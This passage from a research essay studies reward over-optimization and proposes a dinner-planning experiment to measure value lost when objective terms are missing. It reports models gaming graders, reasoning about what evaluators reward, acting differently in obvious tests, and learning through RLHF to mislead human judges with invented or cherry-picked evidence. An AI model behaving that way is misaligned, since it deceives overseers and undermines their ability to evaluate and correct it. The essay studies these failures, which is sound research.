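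The effect of a missing term may also depend on the kind of behavior it covers. The blogger Nostalgebraist suggests that reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate schemes to reach a goal stay confined to graded tasks. If so, leaving plain style out of a rubric could affect every answer a model gives, while leaving out a rule against cheating might matter mostly on graded tasks. This is only a hypothesis, based on everyday experience with two models.

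A visible grader also makes the loss harder to measure. OpenAI's alignment blog describes models that behave correctly in training while pursuing whatever they expect the grader to reward. Training versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. If such a model has lost a concern but can infer that an evaluator cares about it, it may act on that concern during the test, and the measured loss will be too small. Hacker Opus had the opposite problem, since it behaved worst in obvious tests. To measure the loss from a missing term in ordinary use, experimenters need tasks that don't look like tests.

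## Whether human judges can see the loss

Even when a model can't tell that it is being tested, a person or a program still has to score its behavior. Nobody can observe what people would want after full consideration, so every loss curve depends on a substitute judge, which may miss some of the loss.

### Six kinds of judge

| Judge | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A known formula | Exact, and free to apply | Anything its author left out |
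| A gold reward model | Scores any number of outputs cheaply | Flaws unlike those in its training data, and flaws that the proxy also overlooks |
| A language model | Can apply written criteria to almost any task | Flaws that its own tastes favor, such as padding |
| People comparing two outputs | Easier than giving a score | How much better the preferred output is |
| People rating one output | Gives a size as well as an order | Differences near the top of the scale |
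| Outcomes checked later | Catches mistakes that looked good at first | Effects that nobody recorded or that take too long to appear |

The last row comes closest to full consideration. A buyer may be happy with an assistant's advice about a used car until the gearbox fails six months later. But few experimenters can wait six months, and a gearbox can also fail through bad luck rather than bad advice.

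A judge doesn't have to be very accurate to produce a useful curve, as long as its mistakes are random. Suppose it picks the worse of two outputs a fraction e of the time, whatever the outputs are. A true win rate of w then shows up as

e + (1 − 2e)w.

With e = 0.2, true win rates of 50%, 80% and 30% appear as 50%, 68% and 38%. The rise and fall look smaller than they are, but the peak does not move.

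Mistakes in evaluation become a problem when they depend on how hard the system was optimized. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) checked how well ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a human-written summary, predicted people's preferences. It matched their preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained to imitate human ones. On the better summaries from a model trained with human feedback, it matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

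### Curves based on human judgments

The same study produced an early loss curve with people as the judges. Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a reward model on people's choices between short summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained a range of language models against an early version of the reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked the labelers to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, people's preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions, until the two were negatively correlated.

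These labelers were in a good position to notice the loss, because the summaries were under 48 tokens long and the researchers trained the labelers and monitored their work. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) found a similar curve for a 7-billion-parameter model that follows general instructions. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. As optimization against the reward model increased, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose and then fell.

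The researchers then replaced the people with GPT-4, using a single prompt, and the fall disappeared. GPT-4 may have failed to detect the damage, but it had also supplied the labels for training the reward model. Its choices were much more consistent than people's, so the reward model may instead have had fewer errors to exploit. When the researchers added random noise to the simulated labels, the fall came back. Either way, the GPT-4 version would have misled a developer, because it made picking the best of 1,024 answers look much better than reinforcement learning, whereas people preferred the results of reinforcement learning.

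Curves like these are still rare, and researchers usually cite cost as the reason. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) calls human analysis unaffordable and uses a language model to imitate people. That assessment seems too pessimistic for simple tasks. Crowd workers in *AlpacaFarm* cost $242 per model for 805 comparisons. At that rate, measuring ten points on each of ten loss curves would cost about $24,000.

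Some of the human checks can't show a decline. *DMoERM* (2024) used human evaluation at three levels of optimization, up to the best of 6,000 responses, but people compared the new method with rival methods, so the win rates wouldn't change if all the methods got worse together. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generators, the only human judge was one of the researchers, who compared images for 30 prompts. With so few comparisons, a measured win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

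### How often model judges agree with people

In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated judge agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person agreed with that majority 66% of the time. On this measure, the model was almost as good a judge as another human, and it cost one twenty-fifth as much.

More recent figures from harder settings are no higher. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports how closely reward models for robots match human preferences on 1,000 test cases. The best small model had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human preferences when comparing two attempts, but only 0.42 when scoring one attempt at a time. Every model tested did better at comparing than at scoring.

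Some of the disagreement comes from human error. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on two sets of human labels, and the model disagreed with 25% of the labels in one set and 20% in the other. Flipping those labels led to better language models, so many of the original labels were probably mistakes.

Average agreement is also a poor guide to the cases that matter most for a loss curve, where optimization has gone too far. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on a reward model that had learned from about 5 million human votes. The reward kept rising while image quality leveled off and then declined. They picked the best version from the run and asked two language models to compare its images with the original generator's. Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the new images 50.7% of the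 time, and GPT-5.4 only 41.7%. With a different reward model, the figures were 46.1% for Gemini and 51.7% for GPT-5.4. The two judges disagreed about which reward model was worse, so an experimenter with only one judge could have blamed the wrong one.

Ban and colleagues then added rewards for following the prompt and put the improved generator on a public site where people vote without knowing which model made each image. Its rating was 69 points higher than the original's. By the usual formula for such ratings, it would beat the original about 60% of the time, which is between Gemini's estimate of 66% and GPT-5.4's of 57%. People didn't vote on the generators trained on preferences alone, so the decline itself hasn't been measured with human judges.

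### Judges who approve of wrong answers

Optimization can also make human judges less accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training against a reward model.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, the model wrote a short program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests. For programming, the training reward was a stand-in for human judgment, based on whether the program passed the two easiest tests. The judges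 didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgments of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general-purpose reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
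| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to a different mix of questions. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, since each question had two answers to choose from. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage. Their programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that judges tended to write.

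Checking agreement between judges wouldn't have exposed the problem, because on the programming task their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the truth.

However, the study has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training software cut each passage so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model didn't see the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound correct. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general-purpose reward with the full passages, a newer language model and room for the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

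Wen and colleagues replied, in a response included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that popular training software often cuts long inputs. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people in a hurry can't check long articles either. That is a reasonable thing to study, but the original paper had presented its set-up as ordinary practice. The programming result looks more reliable, since cut-off text affected about a third of the problems and the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

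Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, and their criticism mostly concerns how the models became misleading. Whatever the cause, judges who were trying to get the answer right approved far more wrong outputs than before. The study is therefore good evidence that people can be fooled without noticing, but weak evidence that normal training fools them. An experimenter who tracked approval would have seen it rise even though the models were no more useful.

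*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating of 5, an increase of 48%. In a test where it described products, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

Time seems to explain much of the difference between these judges and the ones who noticed the decline in summaries. A two-sentence summary is easy to check against a Reddit post, but few people can check an argument about a 5,000-token story in three minutes. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the same questions. People can often see the loss given enough time, so a sample of slow, careful judgments is a useful check on a large number of quick ones.

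### Better, but by how much?

Even a perfect judge can't measure a loss by saying which of two outputs is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare an answer that fixes a spelling mistake with one that fixes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so both get a win rate close to 100%. Their paper, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proves that no training method using only choices between two outputs can always find the model people like best. Two people might make the same choice in every comparison but disagree about which prompts matter most.

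A win rate near zero is compatible with a small loss, which matters a great deal for the fragility thesis. Even if labelers rejected every heavily optimized summary, those summaries might still convey most of the post.

Ordinary ratings don't solve the problem, because two people who give an essay 4 out of 5 may mean different things by it, and a 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as a 2. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people had rated identical content anywhere from the bottom of the scale to the top, perhaps because they had no real opinion about routine answers. Ratings also can't show improvement beyond the top score. In the summary experiment, the best model got 7 out of 7 for 45% of its summaries, and no later model could score higher on those.

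A scale for measuring loss needs a fixed zero and a fixed top, because win rates alone don't show how large a loss is. Suppose an AI plans a week's holiday for someone who would otherwise stay at home. If its objective omits comfort, it books hard beds. If its objective omits variety, it sends the traveler to the same museum seven days in a row. Hardly anyone would call these losses equal, yet 95 out of 100 judges might prefer a plan made with the complete objective in both cases.

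Anchored ratings are the simplest remedy. The judges see staying at home marked 0 and the full plan marked 100, then place the other holidays on the same scale. If they put the hard beds at 90 and the museum at 10, these scores are the retained value in percent.

Willingness to trade measures value by what people would give up. If the traveler would pay $2,000 for the full plan rather than stay at home, $1,800 for the hard beds and $200 for the museum, the retained values are again 90% and 10%. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five people, who compared pairs of chatbot answers. Each judgment took only about 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice. But the money was imaginary, and people often offer more when they don't have to pay.

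A standard gamble measures value using risk instead of money. The traveler chooses between the museum week for certain and a lottery that gives the full plan with probability p and a week at home otherwise. The experimenter varies p until the traveler has no preference. If a week at home is worth 0 and the full plan is worth 1, the lottery is worth p, so the museum week is worth p too. If the traveler has no preference at p = 0.1, the museum week retains 10% of the full plan's value.

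The gamble can also measure outcomes that are worse than the baseline. Suppose the objective omits safety and the week ends in hospital. The traveler now chooses between staying at home for certain and a lottery between the full plan and the hospital. If they are indifferent when the full plan has a probability of 0.8, the value v of the hospital week satisfies

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v = 0,

so v = −4, a retained value of −400%. A rating scale that stopped at 0 would have made this look like a wasted week.

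Many people dislike gambling, which distorts the results. A cautious traveler might accept the museum week unless the lottery offered at least a 30% chance of the full plan. The museum week's retained value would then be measured as 30% instead of 10%, and the loss would look too small. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices as a way to judge language models but haven't tried them. Using at least two of these methods would be sensible, since they fail for different reasons.

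As with any measure of retained value, the result here depends on what counts as zero. The fragility thesis predicts outcomes worth almost nothing, so testing it requires a comparison with something people consider worthless, such as a blank page instead of a summary, as well as with the model's performance before training.

### Judging a whole future

All of these methods ask people about things they can picture, such as a summary or a holiday. The fragility thesis is about everything that happens after powerful optimizers take over, which is too much for anyone to picture. Critics can fairly ask why opinions about a museum visit should count as evidence about the thesis.

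The best reply is that the thesis depends on claims about how value works that people can test on a small scale. If losing one attribute ruins everything else, some sign of this should appear within a week or a year. An experimenter could ask what share of the value is lost when the same excellent day repeats for a week, a month or ten years. If the share stays at about 10%, defenders of the thesis have to explain why it would approach 100% later. If it climbs steadily, that supports them. The trend can't show where the curve ends, but it is better evidence than intuitions about the far future alone.

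Another possibility is to have people judge the parts of a large outcome and add up their answers. Whitfill and Slocum tested this on a tiny scale, with pairs of models that differed on three prompts. People valued the answers one prompt at a time, then said which model they preferred overall. Choosing a model based on their willingness to pay yielded one they liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% when the choice was based only on which answer they preferred. In the 48 cases where the two methods chose different models, the figures were 92% and 33%.

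But adding up the parts assumes that the value of each part doesn't depend on the others, which the collapse view denies. In Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, a judge who saw only one repetition of the excellent experience would give it full marks. Similarly, a chatbot can tell a million users the same good joke and get an excellent average rating, because each user laughs. Judges have to see many outputs together to notice a loss of variety.

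The loss is harder to see in Yudkowsky's example of a world without consciousness. That world's discoveries might look the same as those of a world full of people enjoying them, so judges couldn't tell the two apart however carefully they examined the outputs. Experimenters could tell the judges that nobody in the world is conscious and ask what such a world is worth. This would measure how much people care about consciousness, but not whether an optimizer had removed it.

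## An experiment that would tell the views apart

To distinguish between the three views, an experiment has to change one term of an objective in small steps, optimize each version hard and have people judge the results on a scale with a fixed zero. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models to answer medical and science questions, using rubrics whose criteria have separate weights. In the medical run with the more accurate grader, three leading models acting as judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain and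 9% on things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues propose reweighting the criteria next. They had no human judges for this comparison and trained each version only once.

The design below is a new proposal, and nobody has run it.

### A week of dinners

The task is to plan seven dinners for a household. Each prompt describes the household, including its budget, tastes and allergies, and offers 50 recipes from an existing collection. The system may use a recipe more than once. There are about 232 million possible plans if the order of the dinners doesn't matter, so a computer can score every one and find the true maximum of any objective.

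The value model has six attributes: taste, nutrition, cost, cooking time, variety and safety for people with allergies. Cooks rate the taste of each recipe in advance, and a program calculates the other five scores. No language model has to grade the plans. This avoids a problem with such graders, which often give credit for content that isn't there. In *MetaRubric* (2026), researchers deleted everything in an answer that met a given criterion, then had language models grade the answer again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the criterion 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 70%. If a term measured its attribute this badly, we would learn little about the attribute by removing the term.

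People then rate a few thousand weeks on a scale where 0 means the household gets no plan and 100 means it gets a plan a professional cook made for it. A week that is worse than no plan gets a negative rating. Experimenters fit a formula to these ratings, starting with a weighted sum of the six scores and adding products of these scores where they improve the predictions.

The experiment includes products because the way attributes combine can matter more than their weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and tested it on separate criteria written by physicians. The model's score fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0 after. With a reweighted rubric, the score after training was 25.3. With the same rubric criteria grouped, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, the score was 34.9.

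The finished formula has to pass two tests. First, it should predict ratings for new households about as well as one person's ratings predict another's. Half of the weeks in this test should come from optimizing rough drafts of the formula, because experimenters can learn little about extreme weeks from ordinary ones. Second, when experimenters optimize the finished formula, people should rate the resulting weeks clearly above the starting model's. If they don't, the formula is missing some concern, and experimenters have to find it and try again. The medical rubrics above would fail this second test. The experiment can't go ahead unless optimizing the full objective produces a gain, because otherwise there is no gain to retain.

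### Altered objectives and controls

Experimenters make 30 altered objectives by cutting the weight of one attribute by 10%, 25%, 50% or 90%, or by removing the attribute. They make a few more by doubling a weight or using a wrong measure, such as the number of ingredients in place of nutrition.

To compare different kinds of error, experimenters need a common measure of size. A simple one is the correlation between the altered and the full objective across the starting model's weeks. If the six attributes are independent and contribute equally to the variation in value, halving one weight lowers this correlation to 0.98, and removing the attribute lowers it to 0.91. To match a wrong measure to a removal, experimenters can blend it with the right one until the correlation is also 0.91. They should recalculate the correlation on the optimized weeks, where it may be very different.

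The most important control is a model trained on the unaltered objective, because a model can improve during training and still lose much of the gain it would otherwise have made. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for one irrelevant habit, such as using certain words, to an otherwise normal reward. Training with the bonus for certain words raised a model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 44.4, which alone would make the bonus look harmless. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4, so the model trained with it achieved only about 35% of that gain.

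Experimenters should also compare two batches of runs on the unaltered objective. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test. Each batch should win about half the time, and any larger gap between their win rates shows how much of the apparent loss is noise.

Another control removes a redundant term. Variety could enter the objective twice, as the number of different dishes and the number of different main ingredients. Removing one and giving its weight to the other should hardly matter, so if ratings change anyway, editing the objective has affected training in some other way. Removing criteria can have such an effect. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored about half of the rubric's criteria, chosen at random, at each training step, and a stronger judge's score for science answers late in training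 rose from 50.4 to 57.4. They suggest that a model can't easily exploit a criterion that keeps disappearing.

Comparing the removal with a random change of equal size shows whether it matters what was removed. To make the random change, experimenters add an unrelated score, computed by a small network with random weights, to the full objective and scale that score until the sum has a correlation of 0.91 with the full objective. If all the scores follow bell curves, picking the best of many weeks retains about 91% of the possible gain after either the random change or the removal. A much larger loss from the removal must then come from something other than its size. Experimenters need several random changes because some will do no harm by luck. Shang and colleagues show that a wrong score usually has little effect on training if it is still below the starting model's average.

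The last control repeats the training with a weakly pretrained model, a small network that has learned only to list seven recipes at random and so has no tendency to avoid repeats or allergens. If removing the variety term harms this network's plans but not the language model's, pretraining was making up for the missing term.

### Optimizing and judging

Each objective gets five levels of optimization: the best of 10 weeks sampled from the starting model, the best of 1,000, an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning, and the full search. Reinforcement learning should have no KL penalty, because a penalty could hide the loss of value.

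Experimenters have to save models early and train for a long time, because the decline can start early or late. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, well over half of the drop in performance on the physicians' criteria came in the first 50 of 300 training steps. Wang and colleagues found that models began to exploit the bonuses between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight set-ups, and never did in the other two.

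Judges read a household's description and see two week-long dinner plans in random order, one from the full objective and one from an altered objective. Without knowing which is which, they rate both on the 0-to-100 scale, so a single task shows which plan they prefer and by how much. Some judges should see four consecutive weeks for the same household, because a lack of variety gets worse with time.

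Language models can help pick out results that deserve a closer look, but they shouldn't replace people. When two language models compared science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one preferred the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

### What each view predicts

Experimenters should publish their predictions before they collect any ratings. The percentages below are somewhat arbitrary, but fixing them in advance stops either side from changing them later. Retained value is measured here against having no plan, and a second analysis should measure it against the starting model's weeks.

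| Measurement | Collapse view | Proportion view | View that it depends on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value retained after removing an attribute | Under 10% for at least two attributes | At least 50%, except perhaps for safety | Very different for removals of equal size |
| Value retained after a 25% cut | High until a sudden drop, which may come earlier or later | At least 95% | Depends on the attribute |
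| Effect of more optimization | Loss keeps growing | Loss levels off early | Depends on which weeks become reachable |
| Harm compared with a random change of equal size | Much greater | Similar | Depends on where the errors fall |

To support the collapse view, at least two attributes must prove essential, because Yudkowsky claims that more than one dimension of value is. Safety alone would prove little, since everyone agrees that a week of dinners that puts someone in hospital is worse than no plan. Variety is the most interesting case because, if the objective omits it, the full search may well return a plan with the same excellent dish all seven nights, a small version of Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom.

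The collapse view would be less plausible if every removal except that of safety still left more than half of the value under the full search, even when judges saw four weeks at a time. The proportion view would be less plausible if a 25% cut often lost a fifth of the value, or if removing cost or cooking time left almost nothing. The third view would be largely unnecessary if the size of the edit predicted the loss well for every attribute and every kind of error, because one simple scale would then be enough. Some results would be inconclusive, such as a single removal that retains 30% of the value.

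### How many comparisons and how many runs

Suppose people prefer the full objective's weeks 55% of the time, and experimenters want an 80% chance of telling this from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of comparisons they need for each condition is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

Detecting a win rate of 60% takes only about 190 comparisons. But if judges pick the worse week by mistake 20% of the time, a true win rate of 55% shows up as 53%, and detecting it takes about 2,200 comparisons.

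Testing 30 altered objectives at five levels of optimization, with 780 comparisons per condition, would require 117,000 comparisons. At the 30 cents per comparison that *AlpacaFarm* paid its crowd workers, this would cost about $35,000, or more if dinners take longer to judge than chatbot answers.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct margin of error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. The dinner experiment should therefore use a new household for every comparison within a condition. It should also use the same households across conditions, so that differences between households largely cancel out.

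Variation between training runs is a more serious problem, because chance differences in a run affect all its weeks. Suppose the true win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With five runs, the average would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, however many comparisons people make. The calculation above requires a total standard error of no more than 1.8 points. Sixteen runs with about 1,500 comparisons in total would reach that precision. Experimenters could start with five runs of each version and plan sixteen for the removals and the unaltered objective, which matter most for telling the views apart.

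A result of "no loss" also needs a margin of error. If 780 comparisons split evenly, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 46.5% to 53.5%. Toxicologists face the same difficulty when they look for a safe dose. *Molecular Signaling Network Motifs Provide a Mechanistic Basis for Cellular Threshold Responses* points out that a study may find no effect only because its sample was small. Experimenters should therefore report the largest loss their data can't rule out, as Kaplan does for changes in a model's behavior.

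### Telling a slope from a step

The simplest curves to compare are a straight line, a quadratic and a threshold, where the loss is zero up to some point and then jumps. The table shows the loss under each curve as a percentage of the loss from full removal. The last column comes from the two-attribute world with floors of 0.

| Cut in weight | Straight line | Quadratic | Threshold between 50% and 90% | Two-attribute world |
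|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 25% | 25 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 0 | 7 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 | 100 | 67 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 50% cut best distinguishes a line from a quadratic. The last column describes a smooth curve, with no jump before the attribute reaches its floor, but with noisy ratings it would look much like a threshold. Five cut sizes are enough to rule out a straight line but too few to establish a sudden collapse.

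Better statistics help only a little. *Comparing statistical analyses to estimate thresholds in ecotoxicology* (Krull, 2020) simulated 36,000 data sets from toxicity experiments, half of them with a real threshold. Standard measures of fit rarely gave strong support to the correct curve. Piecewise regression often supported a threshold, but it also produced many false positives. Spreading the same number of test batches over 15 concentrations instead of five usually gave slightly more accurate estimates.

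Uncertainty about the dose also makes thresholds harder to find. In one set of simulations in *A simulation-based assessment of the ability to detect thresholds*, a test found the true threshold in 99 of 100 trials when errors in measuring people's exposure were small, but in only 37 when those errors were four times as large. This is a reason to plot the loss against the cut in weight, which experimenters know exactly, and to treat estimated distances as a second analysis.

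The full search avoids much of this. It needs no training, so experimenters can cut each weight in steps of 1%, use the value model to see where the loss rises fastest, and then collect ratings on both sides of that point. If the drop in ratings is a real jump, it stays the same size as the two cuts get closer together, whereas on a smooth curve it shrinks. For the trained models, isotonic regression is a sensible first step because it fits the best curve that never goes down, without assuming any other shape. *A non-parametric framework for estimating threshold limit values* (Salanti and Ulm, 2005) uses it to list possible thresholds.

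Averaging can also hide a collapse. If a hundred households each lose everything at a different cut, the average curve slopes gently, so experimenters should look at each household's curve before averaging.

An apparent threshold can also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Its answers hardly changed until that share reached 90%, but with reasoning switched off, they got steadily worse as the share rose. A language model that plans dinners should be tested with reasoning on and off.

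### Why one change at a time isn't enough

Two terms can protect the same thing. Suppose a nutritious week needs many different ingredients. The nutrition term then keeps the dinners varied even without a variety term, and the variety term keeps them fairly nutritious even without a nutrition term. Removing either one does no harm, but removing both makes the week's dinners much worse. An experimenter who removes one term at a time would conclude that neither matters.

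Global sensitivity analysis changes all the weights together and then works out how much of the variation in the loss comes from each one. The usual measures are Sobol indices. If L is the loss and wᵢ is one of the weights, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[L | wᵢ]) / Var(L),

the share of the variation that this weight explains on its own. The total index adds the weight's interactions with all the others. As *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) notes, the difference between the two indices measures the interactions.

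In the example, suppose each of the two terms is missing half the time, independently, and the loss is 1 when both are missing and 0 otherwise. The loss has a variance of 3/16. Whether the variety term is missing explains 1/16 out of the 3/16, so its first-order index is 1/3. The nutrition term also has an index of 1/3, and the remaining third is their interaction. Each total index is therefore 2/3, although removing either term alone changed nothing.

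The gap widens as the number of terms grows. Saltelli (2016) reports that changing one factor at a time leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored in a model with ten factors. The points that differ from the center in only one weight all lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube of possible weights, and in ten dimensions that ball fills only 0.25% of the cube. With six attributes it fills about 8%. These figures exaggerate the problem if the loss changes smoothly, since a few points are then enough to predict the rest, but nobody knows in advance whether it does.

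Estimating Sobol indices takes many runs. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) rates their computing demands as high, and those of the Morris method, which changes one factor at a time from many different starting points, as medium. This hardly matters for the full search, because six attributes allow only 64 combinations of present and missing terms, and a computer can run them all. For trained models, experimenters could use the Morris method to find the weights that matter. They could then train on perhaps a few hundred combinations of those weights and fit an emulator, a statistical model that predicts the loss for the rest. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends Sobol indices only when there are enough runs to make the emulator accurate.

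Sobol indices describe average behavior, but the collapse view is about particular removals. A disaster in one combination out of 64 would barely affect the indices, so experimenters should also publish the worst combinations.

### Would a deliberate error resemble a learned one?

Critics can object that nobody builds a system by deleting one term from a correct objective. Software engineers have the same worry about mutants, small artificial faults they add to programs to see whether tests catch them. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarizes research in which carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of how well tests catch real faults, while hand-planted faults could make the tests look worse than they were. The question is more open for neural networks. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that real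 faults can combine several problems, and that researchers have to check whether a single artificial change behaves like them.

Wang and colleagues found that models discovered a bonus sooner when the habit it rewarded already tended to accompany good answers. A deliberate error unrelated to the task might therefore go unexploited for so long that experimenters would wrongly conclude that the objective was robust.

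The best reply is to produce the same omission by training. Experimenters could train one reward model on ratings from households without allergies, so that it never learns that allergens matter, and another on weeks that are all equally varied. If these learned omissions lose about as much value as deliberate ones of the same size, deliberate errors are a fair substitute for learned ones. If they lose far more or far less, the experiment is still useful, but its curves shouldn't be applied to trained systems. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied included little about what to avoid, so removing a penalty for allergens or repetition is probably more realistic than removing taste.

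### Are the optimizers strong enough?

The fragility thesis is about systems far more capable than today's, so its defenders could dismiss a small loss from a trained model. They would have a harder time dismissing a small loss from the full search, because no optimizer can do better with the same 50 recipes. The full search also finds errors that training may never reach.

However, a more capable system would also have more options, and 50 ordinary recipes may not include anything terrible. Experimenters can test the effect of having more options by repeating the search with 10, 50 and 250 recipes from the same collection, using optimization software where there are too many possible weeks to check. If the share of value lost after a removal levels off as the collection grows, that supports the proportion view. If it keeps rising, even a modest loss with 50 recipes should worry people. No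 dinner experiment can rule out that the trend would change in a much larger world.

### What if the full value model is incomplete?

The formula will certainly be incomplete. It may ignore leftovers, for example, or the pleasure of cooking together. These omissions matter less because people judge the dinners themselves and can mark down a week for a reason the formula leaves out. Kaplan makes the related point that a judge's blind spot cancels out in a before-and-after comparison if it affects both results equally, unless the change falls entirely within the blind spot.

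The cancellation won't be exact. For example, without the cost term, the optimizer may replace cheap dishes, which happened to be quick, with elaborate ones that leave no time to eat together. Judges would count that as part of the loss from removing cost, which is reasonable because a real omission would have the same side effects.

An incomplete formula makes the total loss look too small, because the weeks planned with the full objective are not the best possible weeks. If people rate them at 85 on average and the professional's plan at 100, the experiment misses at least 15 points of loss. To get some idea of how much value is lost through such gaps, experimenters should record how much people's ratings rise each time validation reveals a missing concern and they add it and optimize again. These would be real omissions, made by people who were trying to write down everything that mattered.
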